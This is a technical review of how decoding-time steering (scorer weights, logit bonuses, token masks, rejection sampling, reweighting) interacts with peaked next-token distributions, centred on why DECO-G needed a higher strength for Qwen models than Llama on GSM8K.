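Under greedy decoding, an outside scorer gets a target token chosen only if its signal, multiplied by the steering strength γ, exceeds the log-odds gap between the target and the model's top token. The required γ therefore grows in proportion to the gap. Sampling from the model and discarding unwanted results becomes impractical at much smaller gaps, because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the gap. A token mask works at any gap, but it can force the model to produce text that it would otherwise almost never write.

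### The threshold under greedy decoding

Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for token $x$ and $w(x)$ the scorer's weight, so that the steered probability is proportional to $p(x)\,w(x)^\gamma$. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest product. Taking logarithms, the target beats the model's top token when

$$\gamma \ln\frac{w_{\text{target}}}{w_{\text{top}}} > \ln\frac{p_{\text{top}}}{p_{\text{target}}}$$

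The right side is the log-odds gap, and the logarithm on the left is the scorer's signal. If the scorer gives the target a weight of 0.8 and the top token 0.04, the ratio is 20 to 1 and the signal is 3.0 nats.

| Top token | Target | Gap (nats) | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 5.2 | 1.75 |

In the flatter case, γ = 1 is enough to put the target ahead, with a product of 0.04 against 0.02 for the top token. In the peaked case, the top token still leads at γ = 1, by 0.038 to 0.004, and the target leads by about two to one at γ = 2. The scorer's signal is the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the model's probabilities.

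Deng and colleagues derive their rule from Bayes' theorem, so if $w(x)$ is exactly the probability that the finished text will meet the goal after token $x$, γ = 1 gives the model's own next-token distribution among texts that meet the goal. A higher γ favors the goal more strongly than that. For example, γ = 2 gives the distribution one would get by requiring two independent continuations to both meet the goal. In the peaked row, a perfect scorer with γ = 1 is therefore working correctly when it leaves the top token in place. Only 4% of the continuations after that token meet the goal, but they still outnumber the successful texts that start with the target.

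The target also has to beat every other token, which can put an upper limit on γ. If the peaked example had a third token with a probability of 0.001 and a scorer weight of 0.9, that token would overtake the target once γ exceeded about 13.7. As γ grows, the model's probabilities matter less, and eventually the token with the highest scorer weight is chosen even if it makes a poor sentence. If a third token has both a higher probability and a higher scorer weight than the target, no value of γ will make the target the top token.

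### What sharpening does to the required strength

Suppose that tuning raised every probability to the power $k$ and rescaled the results. The rescaling cancels in a ratio, so

$$\ln\frac{p'_{\text{top}}}{p'_{\text{target}}} = k \ln\frac{p_{\text{top}}}{p_{\text{target}}}$$

Every gap grows by a factor of $k$, and so does the required γ if the scorer's weights stay the same. With $k = 2$, the gap in the flatter example goes from 2.3 to 4.6 nats, and the required γ goes from 0.77 to 1.54.

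Since $p^k w^{k\gamma} = (p\,w^\gamma)^k$, greedy decoding picks the same token from the sharpened model at strength $k\gamma$ as from the original at strength $\gamma$. In this idealised case, multiplying $\gamma$ by $k$ fully offsets the sharpening. Raising the temperature would also work, but only if the software divides the model's logits by $k$ before applying the scorer's weights. Dividing the combined scores afterwards doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks.

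The branching factor doesn't fall in proportion to $k$, so $k$ can't be read directly from it. In the four-token example from the first section, doubling every logit lowers the branching factor only from 3.36 to 2.54. Halving the original branching factor takes a $k$ of nearly 5, because the top two tokens start so close together. A two- to fivefold drop in branching factor, as in the Llama models, therefore doesn't imply a two- to fivefold increase in γ.

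Real tuning also changes the ranking of tokens, which raising their probabilities to a positive power cannot do. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. After SFT, the tuned model's token was the base model's top-ranked token at 78.9% of positions, close to the earlier result. At another 5.5%, it was outside the base model's top three.

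Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards changes fewer positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by two such methods, using text that the trained models had written. The next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one method, DAPO, and at more than 98% with the other. But where DAPO did change the distribution, it sometimes overrode the base model's confident predictions. Power scaling would instead leave confident predictions almost unchanged and sharpen uncertain ones. SFT on the same base model came closer to that pattern, changing many more positions, mostly uncertain ones, and leaving them with much lower entropy.

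More realistically, the tuned gap equals $k$ times the base gap plus a shift that depends on the token and the context. This shift can narrow or widen the gap. If the tuning data contained the format that the scorer is meant to enforce, the tuned model may already rank the target first, in which case the required γ is zero. The gap could be far wider than $k$ times the base gap if the model learned a competing stock phrase from the tuning data.

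### Small pushes when the model samples

Greedy decoding is all or nothing. A bonus of 2 nats has no effect on a gap of 2.3 and completely changes the outcome for a gap of 1.9. Under sampling, every push has some effect. Adding a bonus δ to the target's logit multiplies its exponential by $e^\delta$ and leaves the others alone, so its probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^\delta}{1 - p + p\,e^\delta}$$

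*CreditDecoding* (2025) uses this formula to find the smallest boost that lifts a token over a given threshold. For small pushes, a general rule about softmax is easier to use. As *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) proves, the logarithm of a token's probability changes at the rate of its own logit minus the average rate over all tokens, weighted by probability. If only the target's logit moves, at a rate of 1, the average is $p$. So $\ln p$ rises at a rate of $1-p$, and $p$ itself rises at

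$$\frac{dp}{d\delta} = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, so the same small push moves 25 times as much probability in the even case. It is also 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, which means that a dominant token is just as hard to dislodge as a rare one is to promote. The exact formula gives these probabilities:

| Bonus (nats) | Target starts at 0.5 | Target starts at 0.01 | Target starts at 0.0001 |
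|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.011 | 0.00011 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.027 | 0.00027 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.069 | 0.00074 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.996 | 0.69 |

As the bonus on a rare token grows, the token's probability rises slowly at first and then quickly, because a probability changes fastest around 0.5. The relative increase is large from the start. A bonus of 1 nat multiplies a probability of 0.01 by 2.7 but a probability of 0.5 by less than 1.5. Whether a peaked distribution resists small pushes therefore depends on whether we measure the change in a token's share of draws or the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

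One can also solve the formula for the bonus needed at each step to reach a chosen probability. Raising a token from probability $p$ to one half takes $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ nats, which is 4.6 for a token at 0.01 and 9.2 for one at 0.0001. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this during reinforcement learning to make a model explore. At the ends of sentences where entropy is high, a small network picks a word such as "However" or "Wait", and the software raises that word's logit enough to bring its probability to 0.5.

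*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which describes how the probabilities respond to a small push on any combination of logits. Its diagonal entries are $p(1-p)$, and every entry shrinks to zero as one token approaches certainty. The same limit applies to indirect pushes, such as steering hidden states. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes how next-token probabilities respond to hidden-state steering.

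### How small changes add up

A push that hardly matters at one step can matter over a long text. Suppose a group of tokens with a combined probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.1 nats at every step. Over 1,000 tokens, the expected number from the group rises from 500 to 525. The standard deviation of the count is about 16, so the change is noticeable but not conclusive. If the group's probability is only 0.01, the expected count rises from 10 to 11, well within the standard deviation of about 3.

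The expected change grows in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, while the random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Their ratio is roughly $\delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. For the change to reach four standard deviations, the text would need about 6,400 tokens at $p = 0.5$ but about 160,000 at $p = 0.01$. This assumes that the group's probability is constant. In a real text it varies from step to step, and the steps where it is near 0.5 contribute most of the effect.

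The goal may also be for a word to appear at least once in a text. If the word has a probability of 0.001 at each of 500 steps, it appears in 39% of texts. Adding 0.69 nats to its logit at each step roughly doubles its probability and raises that share to 63%. Under greedy decoding, the same bonus would have no effect unless the word was already within 0.69 nats of the top token at some step.

Small pushes also produce little KL divergence between the steered and original distributions, about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 p(1-p)$ nats per token. For a bonus of $\delta = 0.1$ at $p = 0.5$, this is 0.00125 nats per token, or 1.25 nats over the 1,000 tokens.

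### What a hard constraint costs

A token mask doesn't need to overcome a gap, but it can still move the distribution a long way. Let $Z$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens. The mask divides each of their probabilities by $Z$, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{allowed}} \frac{p_i}{Z} \ln \frac{p_i/Z}{p_i} = -\ln Z$$

If the allowed tokens hold half the probability, restricting sampling to them gives a distribution with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original. The divergence rises to 3.0 nats if they hold 0.05 of the probability, and to 5.3 nats if they hold 0.005.

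Among distributions that always satisfy the constraint, the one that diverges least from the original model is the original distribution restricted to allowed outputs and rescaled to sum to 1. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines this as the ideal output distribution of a constrained model. For any distribution $q$ that uses only allowed outputs, the KL divergence from the original model equals $-\ln Z$ plus the divergence of $q$ from the rescaled distribution, where $Z$ is the total probability the original model gives to allowed outputs. The second term is never negative, and it is zero when $q$ is the rescaled distribution. The result applies to both single tokens and whole answers.

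Greedy decoding needs only a tie with the top token, which is cheaper than certainty. The smallest divergence of a changed distribution from the original that produces a tie is

$$-\ln\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_{\text{top}}} - \sqrt{p_{\text{target}}}\right)^2\right)$$

if the target is the second most likely token. This gives 0.27 nats for probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05, and 1.70 nats for 0.95 and 0.005. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, solves the same problem with the two distributions swapped inside the KL divergence, and there the answers are 0.21 and 0.63 nats. In that direction the cost can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however peaked the model is, because the average runs over the original distribution, where the target hardly counts. So a KL figure says little about the difficulty of steering unless it comes with a direction.

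### Masks that look only one step ahead

Applying a mask at every step differs from conditioning the whole answer on the constraint. Suppose a model starts with token A 95% of the time and token B 5% of the time. Every continuation after B is valid, but only one in a thousand is valid after A. Both tokens are legal at the first step, so a mask leaves A at 95% and then forces the model into a continuation it would otherwise write once in a thousand times. Conditioning on valid answers would choose B 98% of the time. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is 6.6 nats with the mask and 3.0 nats with conditioning.

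A peaked model makes this worse if its most likely opening leads to a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives an example with a limit of five letters per word. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then cannot continue sensibly.

A sudden fall in $Z$ reveals such a dead end, so Lipkin and colleagues use it to correct the mask. Their method generates several drafts in parallel, multiplies each draft's weight by an estimate of $Z$ at every step, and regularly replaces low-weight drafts with copies of better ones. With Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the share of valid JSON documents rose from 68% without constraints to 78% with masking and 90% with five corrected drafts. When the base version of the model translated goals into a formal planning language,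 the figures were 3%, 18% and 53%. Much of the benefit on that task came from avoiding bad openings rather than blocking illegal tokens.

### Drawing again until something fits

The simplest alternative is to sample from the unmodified distribution and reject any sample that breaks the constraint. The accepted samples follow the conditional distribution exactly, even when each sample is a whole answer. If a sample meets the constraint with probability $Z$, this takes $1/Z$ draws on average, which equals $e$ raised to the KL divergence of the conditional distribution from the original. A target with probability 0.05 therefore takes 20 draws on average, and one with probability 0.005 takes 200.

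Resampling is far more sensitive to sharpening than a logit bonus is. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, squaring and renormalizing them doubles the logit bonus γ needed to promote the second token, but raises the average number of draws needed to sample it from 20 to 362.

Whole answers that meet a constraint can be much rarer than that. When Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from the base model Gemma-2B, about one in 435 contained the string "amazing", a surprisal of 6.1 nats. Finding one would take 435 draws on average, but a 95% chance of finding at least one would take about 1,300. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that no fixed number of draws guarantees a valid answer. The chance of success is at most the number of draws times the probability of success on each draw, so ten draws would find "amazing" at most 2.3% of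 the time.

Prompting the model to use the word "amazing" raised the acceptance rate, but it also made the texts more alike and moved the word towards the beginning. Kim and colleagues got better results by training a second model to approximate the ideal distribution, then rejecting drafts that lacked the word. This method accepted 42% of drafts and stayed close to the ideal distribution, but it is not purely a decoding-time intervention because it requires training.

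If top-p sampling removes the target token, no number of draws will produce it. No value of γ will either if the scorer is applied after the truncation.

For a single token, remembering failures solves most of the problem. Lipkin and colleagues remove each rejected token before drawing again. The expected number of rejections is then

$$\sum_{i\ \text{forbidden}} \frac{p_i}{p_i + Z}$$

which counts mainly the forbidden tokens that are likelier than all the allowed ones together. If two forbidden tokens hold 0.95 and 0.045 and the allowed tokens hold 0.005, this method checks about three tokens on average instead of 200. A peak is almost harmless here, since one rejection removes it. In a test on text patterns, the method typically checked two or three tokens per step, and it generated complete strings about 50 times as fast as masking the entire vocabulary.

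*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to whole answers. It stores every invalid opening it finds and subtracts that opening's probability from later draws. The acceptance rate can only rise as the record grows, and the results still follow the exact conditional distribution. The improvement depends on failures showing up early, because if an answer can fail only at its last word, each failure rules out very little.

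### How many samples reweighting needs

Importance weighting keeps every answer sampled from the model and weights each by its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the model. Weighted averages over these answers then estimate averages under the desired distribution. The method can also handle soft preferences, where no answer is strictly forbidden.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples has to be about

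$$n \approx e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{desired}\,\|\,\text{model})}$$

provided that the logarithm of the weight, for answers from the desired distribution, usually stays close to its average. Substantially more samples than this are enough for accurate estimates, and substantially fewer are not. For a hard constraint, the formula gives $1/Z$, the same as for rejection sampling, so keeping the failures with a weight of zero doesn't help.

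The KL divergence of an answer adds up over its tokens, so reweighting long answers takes a very large number of samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis work through a case equivalent to flipping coins. Suppose a model picks tokens from some group half the time, independently at each step, and the goal is 60%. The KL divergence is then 0.02 nats per token. For 100 tokens, the formula gives about 7 samples, but for 1,000 tokens it gives more than 500 million (very roughly, since the logarithm of the weight varies by several nats at that length). Adding 0.41 nats to the group's logits would produce a text that meets the goal in a single pass.

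Other measures can give an even larger sample size. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that when the weights have finite variance, accuracy over a broader class of estimates requires a sample size on the order of the χ² divergence, which averages the weights instead of their logarithms. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that taking logarithms dampens the influence of rare, very large weights, so the KL figure is the lower of the two, and it is already prohibitive for long texts.

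An intervention can move the sampling distribution towards the goal over several rounds. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the vectors that enter the model's output layer, scores the resulting answers with a reward model, and centres the next round of noise on what scored well. It uses several rounds because a single round can need a very large number of samples when the starting distribution is far from the goal. This method reached higher rewards than picking the best of the same number of ordinary samples.

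### Why average entropy is an imperfect guide

The required γ depends on the gap between the top token and the target, and distributions with very different entropies can have the same gap. Suppose one distribution gives the top token 0.50 and ten others 0.05 each, while another has only two tokens, at 0.91 and 0.09. Their entropies are 1.84 and 0.30 nats. In both, the top token is about ten times as likely as the target, so a signal that favors the target 20 to 1 needs the same γ of 0.77 to close the gap. Entropy does matter if the goal is to make the target likely under sampling, because the target's probability then depends on all the other tokens.

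Averaging over steps hides even more, because a model can be very peaked on average and still have many steps at which a light push changes the token. Sharma recorded the next-token distributions of Qwen3-4B, a tuned model, as it answered 500 chat prompts for 128 tokens each. The top token's mean probability was 0.87 and its median was 0.99, but at one step in twenty it was below 0.39. At a similar share of steps, a change of only 0.007 nats was enough to alter the greedy choice, compared with 0.62 nats at the median step. (Both figures use Sharma's direction of the KL divergence.)

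Whether those steps are useful depends on the goal. If the goal is a different synonym, the scorer can wait for an uncertain step. If the goal is a fixed phrase after the final calculation, the scorer has to change the token at that point, where the model may put nearly all its probability on other wording. It may also have to change several tokens, if the model is likely to depart from the phrase after its first word. Whether the full phrase appears then depends on the step with the highest required γ, and the average over the answer is almost irrelevant.

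The scorer's signal also varies from step to step. If it falls from 20:1 to 2:1, the γ needed to close a gap of 2.3 nats rises from 0.77 to 3.3, even if the model's entropy stays the same. *ECO Decoding* (2025) adjusts the strength at each step using the entropies of both the model and the scorer. This is more flexible than a fixed γ, but it doesn't measure the gap to the target. To explain why one model needs a higher γ than another, researchers would have to record the gap and the scorer's signal at the steps where model and scorer disagree, then divide the gap by the signal.

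## Why did format control need twice the strength on Qwen as on Llama?

Nobody has shown why Deng and colleagues had to double γ for the Qwen models. Qwen's lower entropy is a reasonable explanation, since a wider log-odds gap needs a larger γ if the scorer's signal stays the same. But each model had its own scorer, and the researchers recorded neither the gap nor the signal at the steps where steering was needed. There is less support for the suggestion that heavier fine-tuning and preference optimisation sharpened Qwen's next-token distributions, because it comes from comparing three finished models.

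### How the scorer looks ahead

Developers often need answers in a fixed format that a program can read, but adding format rules to a prompt can make the answers worse. The method that Deng and colleagues propose, called DECO-G, therefore splits the prompt. The language model receives only the task, and a separate scorer receives the format. (*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes a different split, in which the model first writes an unrestricted draft and the software then converts it to the required format.)

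For school math problems, the format was the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a number. At each step, the scorer has to estimate, for every possible next token, the chance that the finished text will contain this phrase. Computing this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is not feasible with a large language model, so DECO-G uses two simpler components instead.

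One is a deterministic finite automaton, which tracks how much of the phrase the text has matched. If each word is one token, it needs five states: nothing matched, "The", "The final", "The final answer", and complete. If "total" follows "The", the automaton returns to the first state. After the full phrase appears, it stays in the last state.

The other is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a small statistical model of text. It treats each position in a text as belonging to one of 4,096 hidden states. Each state has its own probabilities for tokens and for the next state, and nothing earlier in the text matters. This makes the sum over continuations manageable. Let $F_r(z,s)$ be the chance of completing the phrase with $r$ tokens left, when the HMM is in state $z$ and the automaton in state $s$. Then

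$$F_r(z,s) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z) \sum_x P(x \mid z')\, F_{r-1}\big(z', \delta(s,x)\big)$$

where $\delta(s,x)$ is the automaton's state after token $x$. With no tokens left, $F_0$ is 1 if the phrase is complete and 0 otherwise, so the software can fill in the whole table by working backwards from the end. To score a candidate token during generation, it averages the table's values over the hidden states, weighted by how probable each one is given the text so far and the candidate.

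Suppose the text has reached "The", and the HMM gives a probability of 0.5 to "answer" after "The final" and 0.8 to "is" after that. If "final" comes next, the probability of completing the phrase immediately is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. If the chance of the phrase appearing later in the text is 0.02, "final" gets a score of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.02, or about 0.41. "Total" gets 0.02, because the phrase would have to start again. If the language model gives "total" a probability of 0.50 and "final" 0.05, multiplying by these scores makes "final" about twice as likely as "total".

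Deng and colleagues show a real case much like this. Llama tends to finish with "The total number of ... is", and the scorer only had to move "final" ahead of "total" to get "The final answer is". Llama's top token was already correct at the other three steps: "The", then "answer" after "The final", then "is".

### Ctrl-G and the text that trains the scorer

DECO-G adapts Ctrl-G, an earlier system that Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. Ctrl-G uses the same combination of automaton and HMM but has no γ, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. Its largest test was on story editing, where the text had to include certain phrases, stay within a word limit, or both. Ctrl-G met the constraints every time with a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, given the constraints in its prompt, met them in 57% of cases when continuing a story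 and 36% when inserting text.

The two systems train the HMM on different text. Ctrl-G uses text that the language model writes without being given a task. According to Deng and colleagues, a tuned model with an empty prompt often writes generic lines such as "Is there something I can help you with?", from which an HMM learns little about solving problems, so they trained each HMM on more than a million answers that its language model gave to 1,000 instructions. On an A100 processor, writing these answers took 56 hours and training the HMM took one hour.

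Ctrl-G reached only 60.6% accuracy on GSM8K because its scorer forced out the phrase "The final answer is" too early, cutting off the reasoning. When asked for the chance that two lottery tickets both win, the model with Ctrl-G immediately wrote "The final answer is 0.36". With DECO-G, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer of 12%.

With one scorer, γ = 1 steered far too hard, but with other scorers it was too weak for Qwen. The right γ therefore depends on the scorer as well as on how peaked the language model is.

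### Results on GSM8K

The test compared DECO-G with prompts that asked for either the phrase or JSON, a structured data format. Each prompt ran with and without Outlines, a program that masks tokens that would break the format. All runs used greedy decoding. The table shows the percentage of answers in the right format, followed by the percentage that were correct:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
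|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the phrase | 96.3 / 82.3 | 98.0 / 83.6 | 97.4 / 90.5 |
| Same, with Outlines | 100 / 81.3 | 99.9 / 82.7 | 100 / 88.3 |
| Prompt for JSON | 64.7 / 51.8 | 93.3 / 74.8 | 66.9 / 61.4 |
| Same, with Outlines | 100 / 75.7 | 99.8 / 79.0 | 99.2 / 90.6 |
| DECO-G | 100 / 85.2 (γ = 1) | 100 / 88.6 (γ = 2) | 100 / 91.7 (γ = 2) |

DECO-G had the highest accuracy on all three models, but its lead on Qwen3 is small. To save computation, DECO-G uses only the 200 most probable hidden states at each step. Using all of them raised accuracy by about a point on Qwen2.5 and lowered it by about a point on Qwen3, which would have cut the lead on Qwen3 from 1.1 points to 0.2. The 5-point gain over prompting on Qwen2.5 is harder to attribute to noise.

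The results don't show how much of the gain comes from steering and how much from a simpler prompt. Another run could have given the models only the task, with no scorer, and extracted the answers by hand.

The first row of the table also shows that when the prompt asked for the phrase, both Qwen models produced it slightly more often than Llama did, so Qwen was not generally hard to steer towards it. Asking for the phrase raises its probability before any scorer is applied. The difficulty with γ = 1 arose when the prompt did not mention the phrase, so it may reflect how each model tends to end an answer by default.

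### What went wrong at γ = 1?

Deng and colleagues write that γ = 1 was too weak to move Qwen away from "its own generation course". They report no scores for Qwen at γ = 1 and no results for values between 1 and 2. The lowest value that works for Qwen could be 1.2 or 1.9, and Llama might have needed only 0.5. "Twice the strength" therefore describes the settings they chose, and the ratio between the minimum strengths could be quite different.

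It is also unclear what failed. A token that makes the phrase impossible gets a score of zero, which stays zero when raised to any positive power γ. As the length limit approaches, the only tokens left are those that continue the phrase. If the software also gives a score of zero to ending the answer before the phrase appears, the phrase has to appear at any positive γ, however peaked the model is. Zhang and colleagues point out that setting every non-zero score to 1 would turn Ctrl-G into an ordinary token mask, which is what DECO-G approaches as γ nears zero.

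One possibility is that Qwen did write the phrase at γ = 1, but only when the length limit forced it to. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a mask that required a sentence to end in "in the park" produced unrelated text with the phrase stuck on the end. Another possibility is that the scorer gave stopping early a tiny positive score instead of zero. If the model put almost all its probability on stopping, that probability could outweigh the score and end the answer without the phrase. A rule against stopping early would fix only the second problem, with no increase in γ.

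### A blurry scorer could also explain it

A perfect scorer already accounts for how peaked the model is. If the model almost never writes "The final answer is" after "The total", a perfect scorer would put the chance of getting the phrase after "total" close to zero and penalise "total" heavily. This penalty grows as the model's preference for other wording gets sharper.

A peaked model might give "total" a probability of 0.95 and "final" 0.005. With the scores from the earlier example, 0.02 and 0.41, "total" stays well ahead at γ = 1. But if this model would really produce the phrase later only once in a thousand times after "total", the HMM's score of 0.02 is too high. With a score of 0.001, "final" would win by about two to one at γ = 1. In this case, doubling γ makes up for the scorer's error.

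HMMs seem likely to make this kind of error. The one in DECO-G never receives the question, so it has to average over many kinds of answers. Deng and colleagues tried giving it the prompt, but the results were almost identical. DECO-G's HMM is also much smaller than the one in Ctrl-G's story-editing test, which had 32,768 hidden states. Such an average will rarely be as confident as a peaked language model that receives the question. So a peaked model may need a higher γ partly because a simple scorer approximates it badly. This is a different mechanism from a wider gap, which could raise the required γ even if the scorer were equally good.

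The paper doesn't compare the quality of the three HMMs. The shortcut of using 200 hidden states probably doesn't explain the difference, because those states held between 97.8% and 99.1% of the probability in all three. But these percentages don't measure how well the full HMMs predict their language models.

### The entropy check

To test their explanation, Deng and colleagues averaged the entropy of each model's next-token distribution over all steps on 100 GSM8K examples. Llama's entropy was clearly higher than either Qwen model's. But the axis of their bar chart ends at 0.7 bits (about 0.49 nats), so even Llama's average corresponds to a branching factor of at most about 1.6, which is quite peaked. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) also found that, on three sets of math problems, about 95% of the tokens Llama-3.1-8B sampled were the most likely ones at their step.

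Most steps have close to zero entropy, so a fairly small share of uncertain steps accounts for much of the average, and those may not be the steps where the closing phrase begins. Qwen could have lower entropy than Llama throughout its calculations but the same gap between "total" and "final", or the reverse.

Average entropy also depends on the mix of tokens in an answer. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), Qwen3-8B had an average entropy of 0.46 on semantic tokens but only 0.03 on digits. At those values, an answer from the same model would average about 0.37 with four semantic tokens for every digit, and about 0.25 with equal numbers of each.

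Llama's tokenizer can encode a number such as 625 as one token, while Qwen's splits it into three digits. If the total uncertainty in choosing the number is 0.3 nats, the average is 0.3 nats per token for Llama and 0.1 for Qwen. Tokenization alone could therefore explain some of the difference in the models' average entropy. Comparing the total entropy of each answer, or the entropy per character, would be fairer.

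The two Qwen models may also differ from each other. In *When Should LLMs Reason?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) add up the entropy of the first 64 tokens of an answer and treat totals above a cutoff as a sign of too much uncertainty. The cutoff that worked best was 32 for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 10 for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. These cutoffs are tuned settings, not average entropies, so they could easily hide a moderate difference between Llama and Qwen2.5. Still, a shared γ of 2 is only weak evidence that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are equally peaked.

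### Was preference optimisation responsible?

Deng and colleagues, citing Ren and Sutherland, suggest that heavier fine-tuning and preference optimisation may have squeezed Qwen's distributions. Their experiment did not include base models or SFT checkpoints, so it cannot show whether Qwen lost more entropy than Llama during post-training, or at which stage.

The comparison is also little more than one Llama model against one Qwen family. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer and probably share many design choices, so their results are not independent. Any consistent difference between Qwen and Llama, such as pretraining data, SFT examples or distillation from a larger model, could explain the result equally well.

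Reinforcement learning on math problems is a particularly plausible alternative explanation. Jin and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 math model this way and found that entropy fell on all kinds of prompts, but more on prompts from the same domain as the training problems. If Qwen had more of this training than Llama, its entropy would be especially low on GSM8K, whatever happened during preference optimisation. Repeating the entropy check on the paper's other two tasks, rating summaries and extracting facts from news articles, would help test this.

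The same training can also affect models differently. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two algorithms, LOOP and GRPO, quickly collapsed entropy in Qwen3 models but not in Qwen2.5 32B on the same benchmark of app-based tasks. Low final entropy is therefore not a reliable measure of how intensively a developer tuned a model.

Skill at the task is a weaker explanation. A model that is better at math should be more certain of each step, but Qwen2.5 scored only 1.3 points higher than Llama when the prompt asked for the phrase. Jin and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between a model's entropy on a prompt and its accuracy on that prompt.

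### Experiments that would isolate the cause

The easiest test would use the models that Deng and colleagues already studied, since they have released the three scorers as *Deco-G HMM Checkpoints*, along with code. Researchers could measure the log-odds gap and the scorer's signal wherever model and scorer disagree. Wider gaps in Qwen would suggest that its peaked distribution is the cause, while weaker signals would suggest that the scorer is. Researchers could also sweep γ from 0.25 to 4 on all three models to find how much strength each needs, provided that they count phrases forced out by the length limit separately from those that arrive at a natural point.

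Under greedy decoding, flattening Qwen's distribution with a temperature of 2 is equivalent to raising γ from 1 to 2, so it would not help find the cause.

Testing whether preference optimisation is responsible requires checkpoints from a single model before and after each training stage, such as those of OLMo 2. These checkpoints share a tokenizer, so the same scorer can be used for all of them. Each checkpoint should continue the same partly written answers, cut off just before the closing sentence, because otherwise the text leading up to that sentence would differ between checkpoints. If the γ needed with the same scorer rises mainly between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and the gaps widen by a similar factor, preference optimisation makes the model harder to steer. If γ rises mainly at SFT, the fine-tuning that Deng and colleagues also mention would be the better explanation.

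Researchers should then repeat the sweep with a new scorer for each checkpoint, trained on that checkpoint's answers. A scorer that adapts well should partly offset the sharpening, because its signal would grow with the gap. If the required γ still rises at least as much as in the first sweep, HMMs of this size are not adapting well to peaked models. A clear jump at DPO would not prove that squeezing caused it, since a narrow reward optimum would produce the same jump.

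## Do sampling settings, watermarks and hidden-state steering also lose influence?

Sampling settings and watermarks both lose influence when a model's distributions are peaked, though temperature can still seriously degrade a small tuned model's output. There is much less evidence on hidden-state steering. The theory doesn't imply that tuned models must resist it, and in one of the few matched comparisons, vectors trained on base models kept 55% to 94% of their benefit in the tuned versions.

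### Temperature and top-p on science questions

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU at four combinations of temperature and top-p. Every prompt included five worked examples, and the models reasoned before they answered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column gives the drop from the first setting to the loosest one as a share of the starting accuracy:

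| Model | τ = 0.6, p = 0.9 | τ = 0.6, p = 1 | τ = 1, p = 0.9 | τ = 1, p = 1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% |

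The 70B pair is the clearest case. Both versions start at about 78%, but the base model loses 14.5 points and the tuned one only 2.6. The 8B pair is less convincing, with losses of 17 and 12.5 points and error margins of four to five points on each score. Yang and colleagues write that tuned models typically lose less than 10% of their score, but only the 70B model is comfortably below that among the three tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct loses about 20%, and the DeepSeek model, which learned from the long reasoning of a larger model, loses about 10%.

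The two settings also interact. Llama-3-70B loses 4 points when the top-p cut is removed and 6 when the temperature is raised, but 14.5 when both are changed. This makes sense, because a higher temperature puts more probability in the tail, most of which top-p would otherwise cut off.

Raising the temperature changes the output less when the distribution is peaked. Suppose only two tokens are possible at a given step. If the less likely one has a probability of 10% at temperature 1, it has 2.5% at 0.6. If it has 0.1% at temperature 1, it has 0.001% at 0.6. Going from 0.6 to 1 multiplies its probability by about 4 in the first case and 100 in the second, but in the second, more peaked case, the model still picks the top token 999 times in 1,000.

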